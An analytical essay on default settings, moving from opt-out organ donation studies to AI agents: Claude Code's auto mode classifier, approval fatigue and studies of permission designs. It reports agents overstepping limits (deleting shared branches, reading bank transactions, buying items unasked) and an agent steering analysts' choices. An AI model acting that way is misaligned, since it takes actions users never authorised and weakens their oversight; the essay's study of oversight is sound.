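Under a soft system, the legal default applies only if neither the deceased nor the relatives expressed a preference, which is rare. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, cite an estimate that changing only the default would lead doctors to recover organs from 0 to 5 percent more people if hospitals respect the family's wishes.

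Opt-out can even make the family's decision harder. If a woman signed up as a donor in an opt-in country, her husband knows she wanted to donate, but if she just never objected in an opt-out country, she may have wanted to donate or may never have thought about it. Dallacker and colleagues describe experiments in which people read a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one, and suggest that unsure families are more likely to refuse. Family refusals rose in Chile after it adopted opt-out in 2010, though they didn't change in Wales.

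Whether families consent also depends on how the hospital approaches them. In one study of cornea donation, 81.6 percent of families agreed when a coordinator asked in person, compared with 55.2 percent by telephone. Spain has the highest donation rate in the world and adopted opt-out in 1979, but donations began to rise only about ten years later. Dallacker and colleagues point to a national network of transplant coordinators and better training as the likely reasons for the rise.

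### What happened when countries switched

Dallacker and colleagues found no evidence that switching to opt-out increased deceased organ donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, using records that run until 2022. The odds that a person became a donor were already growing by 2.69 percent a year. Relative to that trend, the switch was associated with a 1.67 percent fall in the odds, with a range from a fall of 6.58 percent to a rise of 3.51 percent. The data were about 160 times more probable under a model in which the switch had no effect. The team also found no sign that donations grew faster in the years after the switch.

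Steffel and colleagues, reviewing an older and larger body of research, are more favourable to opt-out. Across 14 cross-country studies, donation rates were roughly 30 percent higher on average under opt-out, although some studies found no reliable difference. Most studies that compared a country before and after a switch also found an increase. In Belgium, kidney donations roughly doubled after 1986, but in Chile donation fell by 29 percent over two years.

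The before-and-after studies mostly don't account for changes that were already happening. In Dallacker and colleagues' data, the odds of donation grew by 2.69 percent a year, which would raise them by about 30 percent in ten years with no change in the law. Such gradual growth can't explain Belgium's sudden doubling, but the studies there had no comparison group, and transplant medicine was advancing quickly in the 1980s.

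Comparing countries has another weakness, because opt-out and opt-in countries differ in more than their donation laws. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) examined 26 countries, and most of the opt-out countries had Catholic majorities while most of the opt-in countries didn't. The study still found more transplants from deceased donors under opt-out after adjusting for religion and health spending, but no adjustment can account for every difference between countries.

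Following the same country over time avoids much of this problem, so the recent studies of switches deserve more weight, though they also have limits. Dallacker and colleagues could use only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified, mainly because many of the others had switched before reliable records began. They also estimated one average effect for all five, which could hide a rise in some countries and a fall in others. Relatives must consent in at least three of the five, so the findings are weak evidence about strict systems like Austria's. Where families keep the final say, changing the default alone probably has at most a small effect.

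### Fewer living donors

A healthy living person can donate a kidney or part of their liver, and about 39 percent of kidney transplants worldwide come from living donors. Opt-out laws don't apply to living donors, but may still affect how many come forward. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. They estimated how donor numbers in each switching country differed from what the trend in the opt-in countries would predict. The table gives the yearly change in donors per million people, and an asterisk marks estimates statistically distinguishable from zero.

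| Country | First full year of opt-out | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak Republic | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2006 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2016 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | 2021 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | 2021 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

Under opt-out, the number of deceased donors rose by 7 percent on average, which could easily be due to chance, while the number of living donors fell by 29 percent. The total number of donors fell by 3.38 per million, but this estimate is so uncertain that opt-out might have increased it. Donor counts also don't fully measure the benefit to patients. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys and a living donor only one, but patients who receive a living donor's kidney tend to live longer and have a better quality of life. Survival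 matters most, and Golsteyn and Verhagen (2021) noted in *Deceased by default* that no earlier study had explicitly examined how consent systems relate to deaths among organ patients.

The 29 percent figure needs some caution because the three countries with clear individual falls in living donors all switched to opt-out during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants. The comparison with opt-in countries corrects for this only if the pandemic affected both groups equally. Güntürkün and colleagues repeated the analysis without the years from 2020 onwards and found effects in the same direction, but the only switching countries left were the Slovak Republic, Argentina and Wales, none of which had a statistically clear fall of its own.

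The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, *Negative Spillover Effects of Opt-out Defaults* (2024), deceased donors rose by a statistically significant 18 percent and living donors fell by 62 percent. Its data covered 33 countries, seven of which switched, and ended in 2019. The fall in living donors was smaller in absolute terms than in the later version, at 3.56 per million, but larger as a percentage because the switching countries in the preprint's sample started with fewer living donors. In both versions, deceased donors rose and living donors fell, but the sizes of these changes depend on the countries and years covered.

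Güntürkün and colleagues think that people are less willing to become living donors under opt-out because they believe it has solved the organ shortage. In one experiment, 1,721 Germans and Austrians imagined living under opt-in or opt-out, with either 15 or 85 percent of the population registered. Those who imagined opt-out with 85 percent registered were more likely to think there were enough organs than those who imagined opt-in with 15 percent. They were also less willing to give an organ to a friend, distant relative or acquaintance, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Willingness to give to close family didn't detectably differ.

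This belief may contribute to the 29 percent fall, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. Altruistic donations made up only about 10 percent of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–2020 and 7 percent in the United States in 2021. Even if these figures leave out some gifts to friends and distant relatives, a fall that large would probably require family donations to drop too. In another experiment, Swiss participants who read a realistic account of opt-out became less confident that it would provide enough organs, but their average willingness to donate barely changed.

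Felder and Abbasi propose that people respond to the real supply of organs. In their model, someone gives a kidney to a relative if

*αu* − *l* ≥ *p* × *αu*

where *u* is the patient's benefit from a transplant, *α* is how much the donor cares about that benefit, *l* is the cost to the donor, and *p* is the patient's chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney instead. As *p* rises, fewer relatives have reason to donate. Doctors may respond too. In a Spanish survey, 83.4 percent of patients on the waiting list had never heard from their doctors that living donation was an option.

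Felder and Abbasi estimated the size of this effect using changes in deaths from accidents and other external causes, which alter the supply of kidneys from deceased donors but should otherwise have little influence on living donation. Each extra kidney from a deceased donor reduced living donations by 0.36. They also estimate that opt-out adds 6.9 deceased-donor kidneys per million people, which would mean about 2.5 fewer living donations and a net gain of 4.4 kidneys. *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates* (Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson, 2014) compared 48 countries and also found more kidney transplants in total under opt-out. The difference was 26 percent, according to the review by Steffel and colleagues.

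These gains depend on opt-out producing many more deceased donors, which the studies of countries that switched did not find. Güntürkün and colleagues estimate 1.21 extra deceased donors per million, who would supply about two kidneys. At Felder and Abbasi's rate, those kidneys would reduce living donations by about 0.7, far less than 4.59. Either people overestimate what opt-out has achieved, as Güntürkün and colleagues argue, or the estimated loss of living donors is too large, or both.

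### What to count when testing an agent

When a developer tests a new default for an agent, acceptances are the easiest result to count. Suppose the subscription agent switches from asking first to acting unless stopped, and cancellations rise from 20 to 80 per hundred users, as in the earlier example. The agent's log would record 60 more cancellations per hundred users and few objections. But a count of acceptances, like the 98 percent consent rate in opt-out countries, would only measure how many people didn't object.

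The developer could follow those 60 cancellations for six months. In a hypothetical result, 10 never go through because the merchant insists on hearing from the account holder, 15 users would have cancelled by then anyway, and another 10 miss the service and sign up again. These groups correspond, respectively, to the family's decision at the hospital, the catch-up in pension contributions and the cash withdrawals. If the groups don't overlap, the default has produced a lasting change for 25 users rather than 60.

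Measuring this requires a comparison group, ideally created by assigning users to the two designs at random. The developer should keep counting people after they stop using the agent, since the pension results looked much better when researchers followed only the employees who stayed. Card statements are better evidence than the agent's log, because an agent can record a cancellation that the merchant never processes. The count also has to continue after the action takes effect, since the old 85 percent figure for automatic pension increases was so high partly because researchers counted refusals before most of the increases happened.

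Side effects are harder to find because they occur where the developer isn't looking. People who believe opt-out has solved the organ shortage may be less willing to donate a kidney. Similarly, users who believe the agent catches every unwanted charge may stop reading their statements, and could then miss a charge on a card the agent can't see. A developer could check whether users of each design still notice and dispute wrong charges on their other cards.

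Recording where each cancellation failed also helps. If most fail because merchants ignore the agent's requests, changing the default again will achieve little, and the developer should work on getting merchants to accept the requests. Spain changed its organ donation default by law, and its donation rate rose a decade later, after hospitals had coordinators to talk to families.

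## How well users check an agent's actions

Ask-first looks like the safer design for users who stay silent. For those who respond, its protection depends on whether they consider each request before approving it. If a user approves every prompt unread, everything the agent proposes goes ahead, just as it would for a silent user whose agent acts unless stopped. But the log then records a human decision behind each action.

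Most evidence on how well users check an agent's actions comes from coding agents, which ask for approval far more often than a subscription agent would. Fixing one bug can require running dozens of commands on the user's computer, and a single command can delete files or send private data elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

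### Anthropic's case for automated review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic instead made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, except where users or their administrators had already chosen another mode. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment, and the agent then usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

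Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change by reporting that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve individual actions by reflex. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

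Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them.

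| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught almost nothing that the classifier missed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

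Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

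On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three subscriptions. Its published data cover only Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. The page also warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

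### Does the evidence support the change?

Anthropic was studying its own product and had a commercial interest in the answer, since people get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. Its evidence therefore needs close examination, and the 97 percent approval rate is the weakest piece. If 30 of every 1,000 prompts propose something the user doesn't want, a perfectly attentive user would reject those 30 and approve 97 percent. A user who rejected 30 prompts at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one of the unwanted actions. We can't tell these two users apart by their approval rates. A high rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved rejection, and most requests are probably routine.

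The 39 percent figure shows that many users read plans, but we can't infer from it how many prompts they should have rejected. A user who rejects a plan in Claude Code stays in planning mode and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a revision. A plan also contains many decisions that someone might want to change, while a prompt usually concerns one command.

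The experiment avoids this problem because every planted command deserved rejection. Its main weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose only copy of a project was on the machine would presumably look harder at a command to delete it. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. To match the classifier, people with something at stake would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That seems unlikely for typical users, though some careful ones may manage it.

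Users know what they meant better than any classifier does, and the planted commands also gave them no chance to use that knowledge. An earlier engineering post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). The agent prepared to delete branches on a shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A user who reads the prompt to approve that deletion knows at once whether it is what they meant, while a classifier has to infer this from the conversation.

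Inferring consent was the classifier's main difficulty. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch an agent that goes too far. Anthropic concedes in its post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

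Habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it, probably explains part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. But the announcement doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point for each tester. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habituation within a session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even near the start.

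The real sessions are harder to interpret because both percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and that ten in each contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be about 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but the announcement doesn't give the flagging rates needed to rule it out.

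Users had also chosen their own mode, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they followed this advice, manual sessions would have included more of the work that could cause serious harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode but goes back to checking each step by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

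Manual sessions may also have contained actions that nobody reviewed. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broad rules, so part of its advantage may come from checking commands that users had exempted. That would make it safer than manual mode as people use it, but not necessarily safer than a person who reads the prompts.

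The evidence supports automated review as a default for people who would otherwise click through prompts, and the experiment suggests that most people would. The evidence doesn't show that the classifier does better than an attentive user who knows the system at risk. It also provides little information about the other Claude apps, where the agent might be sending an invitation or buying a ticket, and where the user may not be a programmer.

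### Ordinary users and everyday requests

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of sorting email, travelling to an airport and finishing plans for a trip. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

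Yan compared three permission designs. In the ask-first design, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the automated design, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 participants. In the third design, 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

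The standing rules protected people least, even though people set them calmly and in advance. After statistical adjustment, this design blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than ask-first and 14.5 points less than the automated design, though the second difference could be due to chance after Yan's correction for multiple comparisons. The necessary actions mostly went ahead under all three designs.

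The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, which the assistant never needed, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Participants usually approved the requests they then received during the day. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead under this design.

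The table shows how often participants approved each kind of overreach when the assistant asked them.

| Overreach | Ask-first | Automated design | Standing rule of "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
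| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Under the automated design, the model identified every case of overreach, but participants still approved 46 percent of them. An automated check that refers doubtful actions to the user therefore works only if the user answers correctly. Claude Code's auto mode depends less on the user because it usually blocks the action and lets the agent try something else.

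It's unclear why people with standing rules approved so much. Those who chose "never" didn't see the relevant prompts, so the people who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even counting everything that "never" rules blocked, 60 percent of the overreach went ahead, against 40 percent under ask-first. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already taken precautions, but Yan didn't test this. The groups were small, and Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, although the result was similar among those assigned at random.

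Under ask-first, Yan's participants denied 60 percent of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Session length can't explain much of the gap. Yan's sessions were shorter, with at most 18 prompts, but the testers were already missing most dangerous commands early on.

A likelier reason is that Yan's participants had nothing to do but supervise. They were told to make decisions as though overseeing a new assistant, whereas the testers were coding and the prompts interrupted them. Yan had also made participants wary by first asking whether an assistant should, for example, read their private messages without being asked. Seven in 18 of the requests that followed were questionable, so participants had reason to expect more, whereas a tester saw only one dangerous command in a whole session.

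Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", whereas the testers saw commands, which take even professionals more effort to understand.

The two studies also count different things as failures. It's hard to think of a good reason to approve a clearly dangerous command, but someone might want $12 travel insurance or a call to confirm their flight. Yan counted these as overreach because nobody had asked for them, so some of the approvals in the table are probably considered decisions. Real users see mostly harmless requests while busy with something else, so their situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each matters.

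### What an approval reveals about attention

An approval is evidence that a user wants an action only to the extent that people approve wanted actions more often than unwanted ones. Yan's ask-first participants approved 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent of the overreach, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. If we were already 90 percent sure that a user wanted an action (odds of 9 to 1), an approval would multiply those odds by 2.3 and make us about 95 percent sure. Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, so their ratio can't be higher than 1.16 to 1, even if they approved every safe command. An approval from them would make us at most about 91 percent sure.

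Refusals are much more informative than approvals. Yan's participants refused 60 percent of overreach but only 6 percent of necessary actions, so a refusal would lower our confidence that the action was wanted from 90 percent to about 47 percent. These calculations treat all overreach as unwanted. If some participants wanted the insurance, approvals are somewhat more informative than we calculated.

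People's own accounts suggest that their attention varies with the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about approval prompts. Of those 107, nearly half said they read the prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges. Giving little thought to a request to read a file may be sensible, especially if the agent is working in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.

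Independent evidence suggests that this selective attention isn't reliable. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, the figure was 21 percent. Developers who carefully reviewed the code that agents wrote were about as likely as the rest to approve at least one type of action this way, at 61 percent. The figure was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70 percent) than among those who didn't (43 percent), and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so they may well sound more careful than they are.

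Even close attention doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run a program called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains, which the user can't tell from the prompt.

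People can also understand a proposal, think about it, and still mostly accept the agent's view. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent on a study that required several judgment calls. For each call, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Following good arguments for a defensible option isn't careless, but many of the analysts would have made the opposite choice if the agent had favoured it.

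An approval is most informative when prompts are rare, describe the effect in plain words, and concern something the user might well refuse. If an agent that manages subscriptions asks once a month whether to cancel a named service at a stated price, a "yes" probably means the user wants it cancelled. The same answer means much less if the agent asks several times a day. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so the agent shouldn't treat a long run of them as permission to stop asking. It could instead propose a narrow rule, such as cancelling any free trial before the first charge, and ask the user to confirm it.

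## Calculating when an agent should act, ask or wait

An agent that can't be sure what a user wants can estimate how likely the user is to want an action, and weigh the possible benefit against the possible harm. LookOut, a 1990s program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook, worked this way. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It then opened the calendar, asked whether to open it, or did nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains the reasoning behind these choices.

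### Thresholds for acting and asking

Let *q* be the probability that the user wants the action. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if they do want it and *H* the harm of acting if they don't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting then has an expected value of *qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*, which is positive only if

*q* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should act only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the user wants the action.

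The threshold depends on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so LookOut should need more confidence before opening one. Someone in a hurry loses more if LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

Asking is usually a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, because answering takes effort, but much better if they don't. Horvitz therefore uses two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

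In the subscription example, suppose that cancelling an unwanted subscription saves the user $10. Cancelling one they wanted to keep costs them $200, because they lose their old price. Reading and answering a question takes $1 worth of their attention. If the user always answered correctly and in time, the agent should do nothing when *q* is below 10 percent, act when it is above 99.5 percent, and ask in between.

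But users often don't answer. LookOut waited for a while and then withdrew its question, so its default was inaction. This did little harm because the user could still open the calendar with a click, but a subscription agent's default has larger consequences.

### How much the default matters

Let *r* be the chance that the user replies correctly and in time. Under ask-first, a wanted cancellation happens only if the user approves it, so the design is worth *rqB*. Under act-unless-stopped, every wanted cancellation happens, but so does an unwanted one if the user fails to object. That design is worth *qB* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*H*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

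(1 − *r*)[*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*]

The expression in square brackets is the value of acting without asking, and 1 − *r* is the chance that the user stays silent. The default matters only for silent users, and acting is the better default only if *q* exceeds the same threshold as before, *H*/(*B* + *H*). If more people reply, the default matters less, but which default is better doesn't change.

Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the user wants to cancel, and the user has a 30 percent chance of replying. Act-unless-stopped is then worth $7.70 less than ask-first, since 0.7 × (0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $200) = −$7.70. It becomes the better default only if the agent is more than 95.2 percent sure.

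An undo option can reverse this result. If the merchant will restore a cancelled subscription at the old price, and this reduces the average harm to $40, act-unless-stopped becomes $3.50 better than ask-first and the threshold falls to 80 percent. The table shows the expected value of each policy compared with letting the subscription renew, without counting the attention each policy requires.

| Policy | Mistaken cancellation costs $200 | Mistaken cancellation costs $40 |
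|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Cancel without notice | −$11.00 | $5.00 |
| Ask-first | $2.70 | $2.70 |
| Act-unless-stopped | −$5.00 | $6.20 |

Without the undo option, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 10 percent to below 4.8 percent before it should act on silence. Reducing the harm from each mistake may well be easier than that.

Even if undoing a cancellation costs nothing, however, the average harm falls from $200 to $40 only if four in five affected users notice the mistake and undo it in time. These users have already failed to respond to one message. Some will notice when the service stops working, but an undo option does little for someone in hospital for a month.

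### What silent users want

The calculation so far assumes that users who reply and users who stay silent are equally likely to want the cancellation. If they aren't, *q* should be the probability that a silent user wants it, which can differ greatly from the probability for all users.

Suppose again that 90 percent of all users want to cancel and 30 percent reply. If everyone who replies wants to cancel, only 86 percent of the silent users do, and act-unless-stopped is worse than ask-first by $14 per user. If only 70 percent of those who reply want to cancel, nearly 99 percent of the silent users do, and act-unless-stopped is better by $4.90, even without an undo option. The same overall percentage can therefore support either default.

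It's hard to know in advance which case is more realistic. Someone who stands to lose $200 has more reason to reply than someone who stands to gain $10, so the silent users would mostly be people who want to cancel. But users who are away won't reply, however much they stand to lose. Past replies can't settle the question because they don't show what silent users want. To find out, a developer could pick some silent users at random and keep contacting them until nearly all had answered.

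An agent can also try to use people's behaviour to predict what they want. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to judge from someone's computer activity whether an assistant should offer help. One language model working alone offered help so freely that only 15 percent of its offers counted as correct on the paper's benchmark. When the small model decided when to offer, 57 percent of offers were correct, and the assistant missed few real opportunities to help.

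The assistant offers help when the small model's score reaches 0.5. The scores aren't exact probabilities, because training gave less weight to the more common kind of example. Even if they were, a threshold of 0.5 would be right only when an unwanted offer does as much harm as a wanted one does good. That may be roughly true of a suggestion people can ignore, but the threshold would be far too low for cancelling a subscription.

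### Wrong answers and the cost of asking

Users also make mistakes when they reply. If they make the same mistakes under both designs, the difference between the two defaults doesn't change, because a wrong reply leads to the same outcome under either one. But mistakes make asking less valuable. If replies were always correct, a reply about the subscription would be worth $9. At the approval rates of Yan's ask-first participants (94 percent for necessary actions, 40 percent for overreach), it would be worth only 46 cents on average, which is less than the $1 of attention it takes to answer.

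Silence also makes asking less valuable. If the message costs every user $1 of attention but only 30 percent reply, asking first is better than doing nothing only when *q* is above 33 percent, and better than acting without notice only when *q* is below about 96 percent. When every user was guaranteed to answer, those thresholds were 10 and 99.5 percent.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to agents that can choose among several questions. For each question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its best decision. It asks the question with the largest estimated improvement, and stops when no improvement would justify the burden of asking. The team compared this rule with the usual approach of asking until the agent's confidence passes a fixed level, which can't take account of how much is at stake. The rule matched or beat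 the best hand-tuned confidence level in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping.

The possible answers in this method are "yes" and "no" or a list of options, so the agent doesn't account for silence. Without an undo option, asking about the subscription is worth $9 if the user is certain to answer, before subtracting the cost of attention. If there is a 70 percent chance of no reply, asking is worth only $2.70.

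### Limits on interruptions

Assigning a fixed penalty to each question is also too simple, because each question can reduce the attention that users give to the rest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two programs that refer a coding agent's risky actions to a human reviewer. The program that refers five hundred actions a day gets worse results than the one that refers five, because the reviewer can't keep up. These findings come from modelling rather than observing reviewers, but the fall in rejections during Anthropic's experiment is consistent with them.

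One remedy is an *interruption budget*, a limit on how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested such budgets in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), using eight AI models on customer-service and shopping tasks. They counted each question as using one unit of the simulated user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Two human annotators compared pairs of conversations that had equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher attention total to be more tiring 75 percent of the time.

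With unlimited questions, the agents scored 49.4 out of 100 on average. The table shows what happened under each budget.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The agents kept between 86 and 94 percent of their total score under these budgets. This understates the loss, because agents that never asked anything already earned more than two thirds of the score earned with unlimited questions. Agents allowed a single question kept only about half of what asking had added.

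The best limit on the number of questions depends on how well the agent asks them. On one set of telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With an illustrative penalty for taking up the user's attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13 percent, with little loss in score.

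Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent. A rule adapted from Dong and colleagues didn't reduce it at all. This doesn't quite contradict their results, since the adapted rule estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs rather than how much it would improve the final decision.

An agent that has used up its budget still needs a default. In this study, it carried on without the answer unless the company's rules required confirmation. Carrying on is reasonable for choosing between two similar products but risky for a cancellation that can't be undone. The simulated users answered when asked, so the results show the burden of asking but not what happens when people ignore the question.

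Commercial agents may not make such calculations. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) examined public material about five widely used coding agents and found no evidence that any of them estimates how much an interruption would burden its user. However, companies don't publish everything about how their products work.

### When to make everyone choose

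Any single default will be wrong for many people if users want different things. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) worked out when it is better to require an active choice than to set a default. They began with a large American financial company. Until November 1997, it gave new employees 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. After that, employees who wanted to join had to phone. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among those who had received the form. These employees had immediately chosen savings rates that the others took up to 30 months to reach.

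The case for active choice rests on procrastination, and a simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a bad default costs someone *L* a month, and correcting it takes effort worth *c*. The person gives future costs only a fraction *β* of the weight they give to today's. Correcting the default today costs *c*, while leaving it until next month feels like a cost of *β*(*c* + *L*). They will put it off if

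*β*(*c* + *L*) < *c*

If *β* is 0.5 and the effort of changing a default is worth $10, people put it off whenever the default costs them less than $10 a month. Someone losing $11 a month changes it at once. Someone losing $9 a month may keep planning to change it next month and lose $108 in a year, while someone losing ten cents a month never changes it but loses only $1.20 a year. The people who lose most are those whose default costs them slightly too little each month to make them act.

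In the full model, the effort of changing the default varies over time, so people can have a good reason to wait for a quiet day. They also foresee their own procrastination. Whoever sets the default knows how much preferences vary but not what each person wants. A default in the middle of the range works best when people want similar things and procrastinate little. If preferences vary more but procrastination is still mild, it's better to set the default towards one end. People who want something far from the default then lose enough by keeping it that they act promptly, while those near it can take their time.

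Active choice is best when people procrastinate a lot and want different things. If they procrastinate badly enough, it's best even when their preferences are fairly similar. It forces people to choose at what may be a bad moment, but it saves them from months of delay.

The model assumes that people know what they want better than whoever sets the default. Carroll and colleagues think this is plausible for how much to save but not for how to invest it, so they favour a default for investments. Active choice also requires a way to get people to answer. Only 5 percent of employees failed to return the pension form, even though there was no penalty, probably because it came with other forms that the law required.

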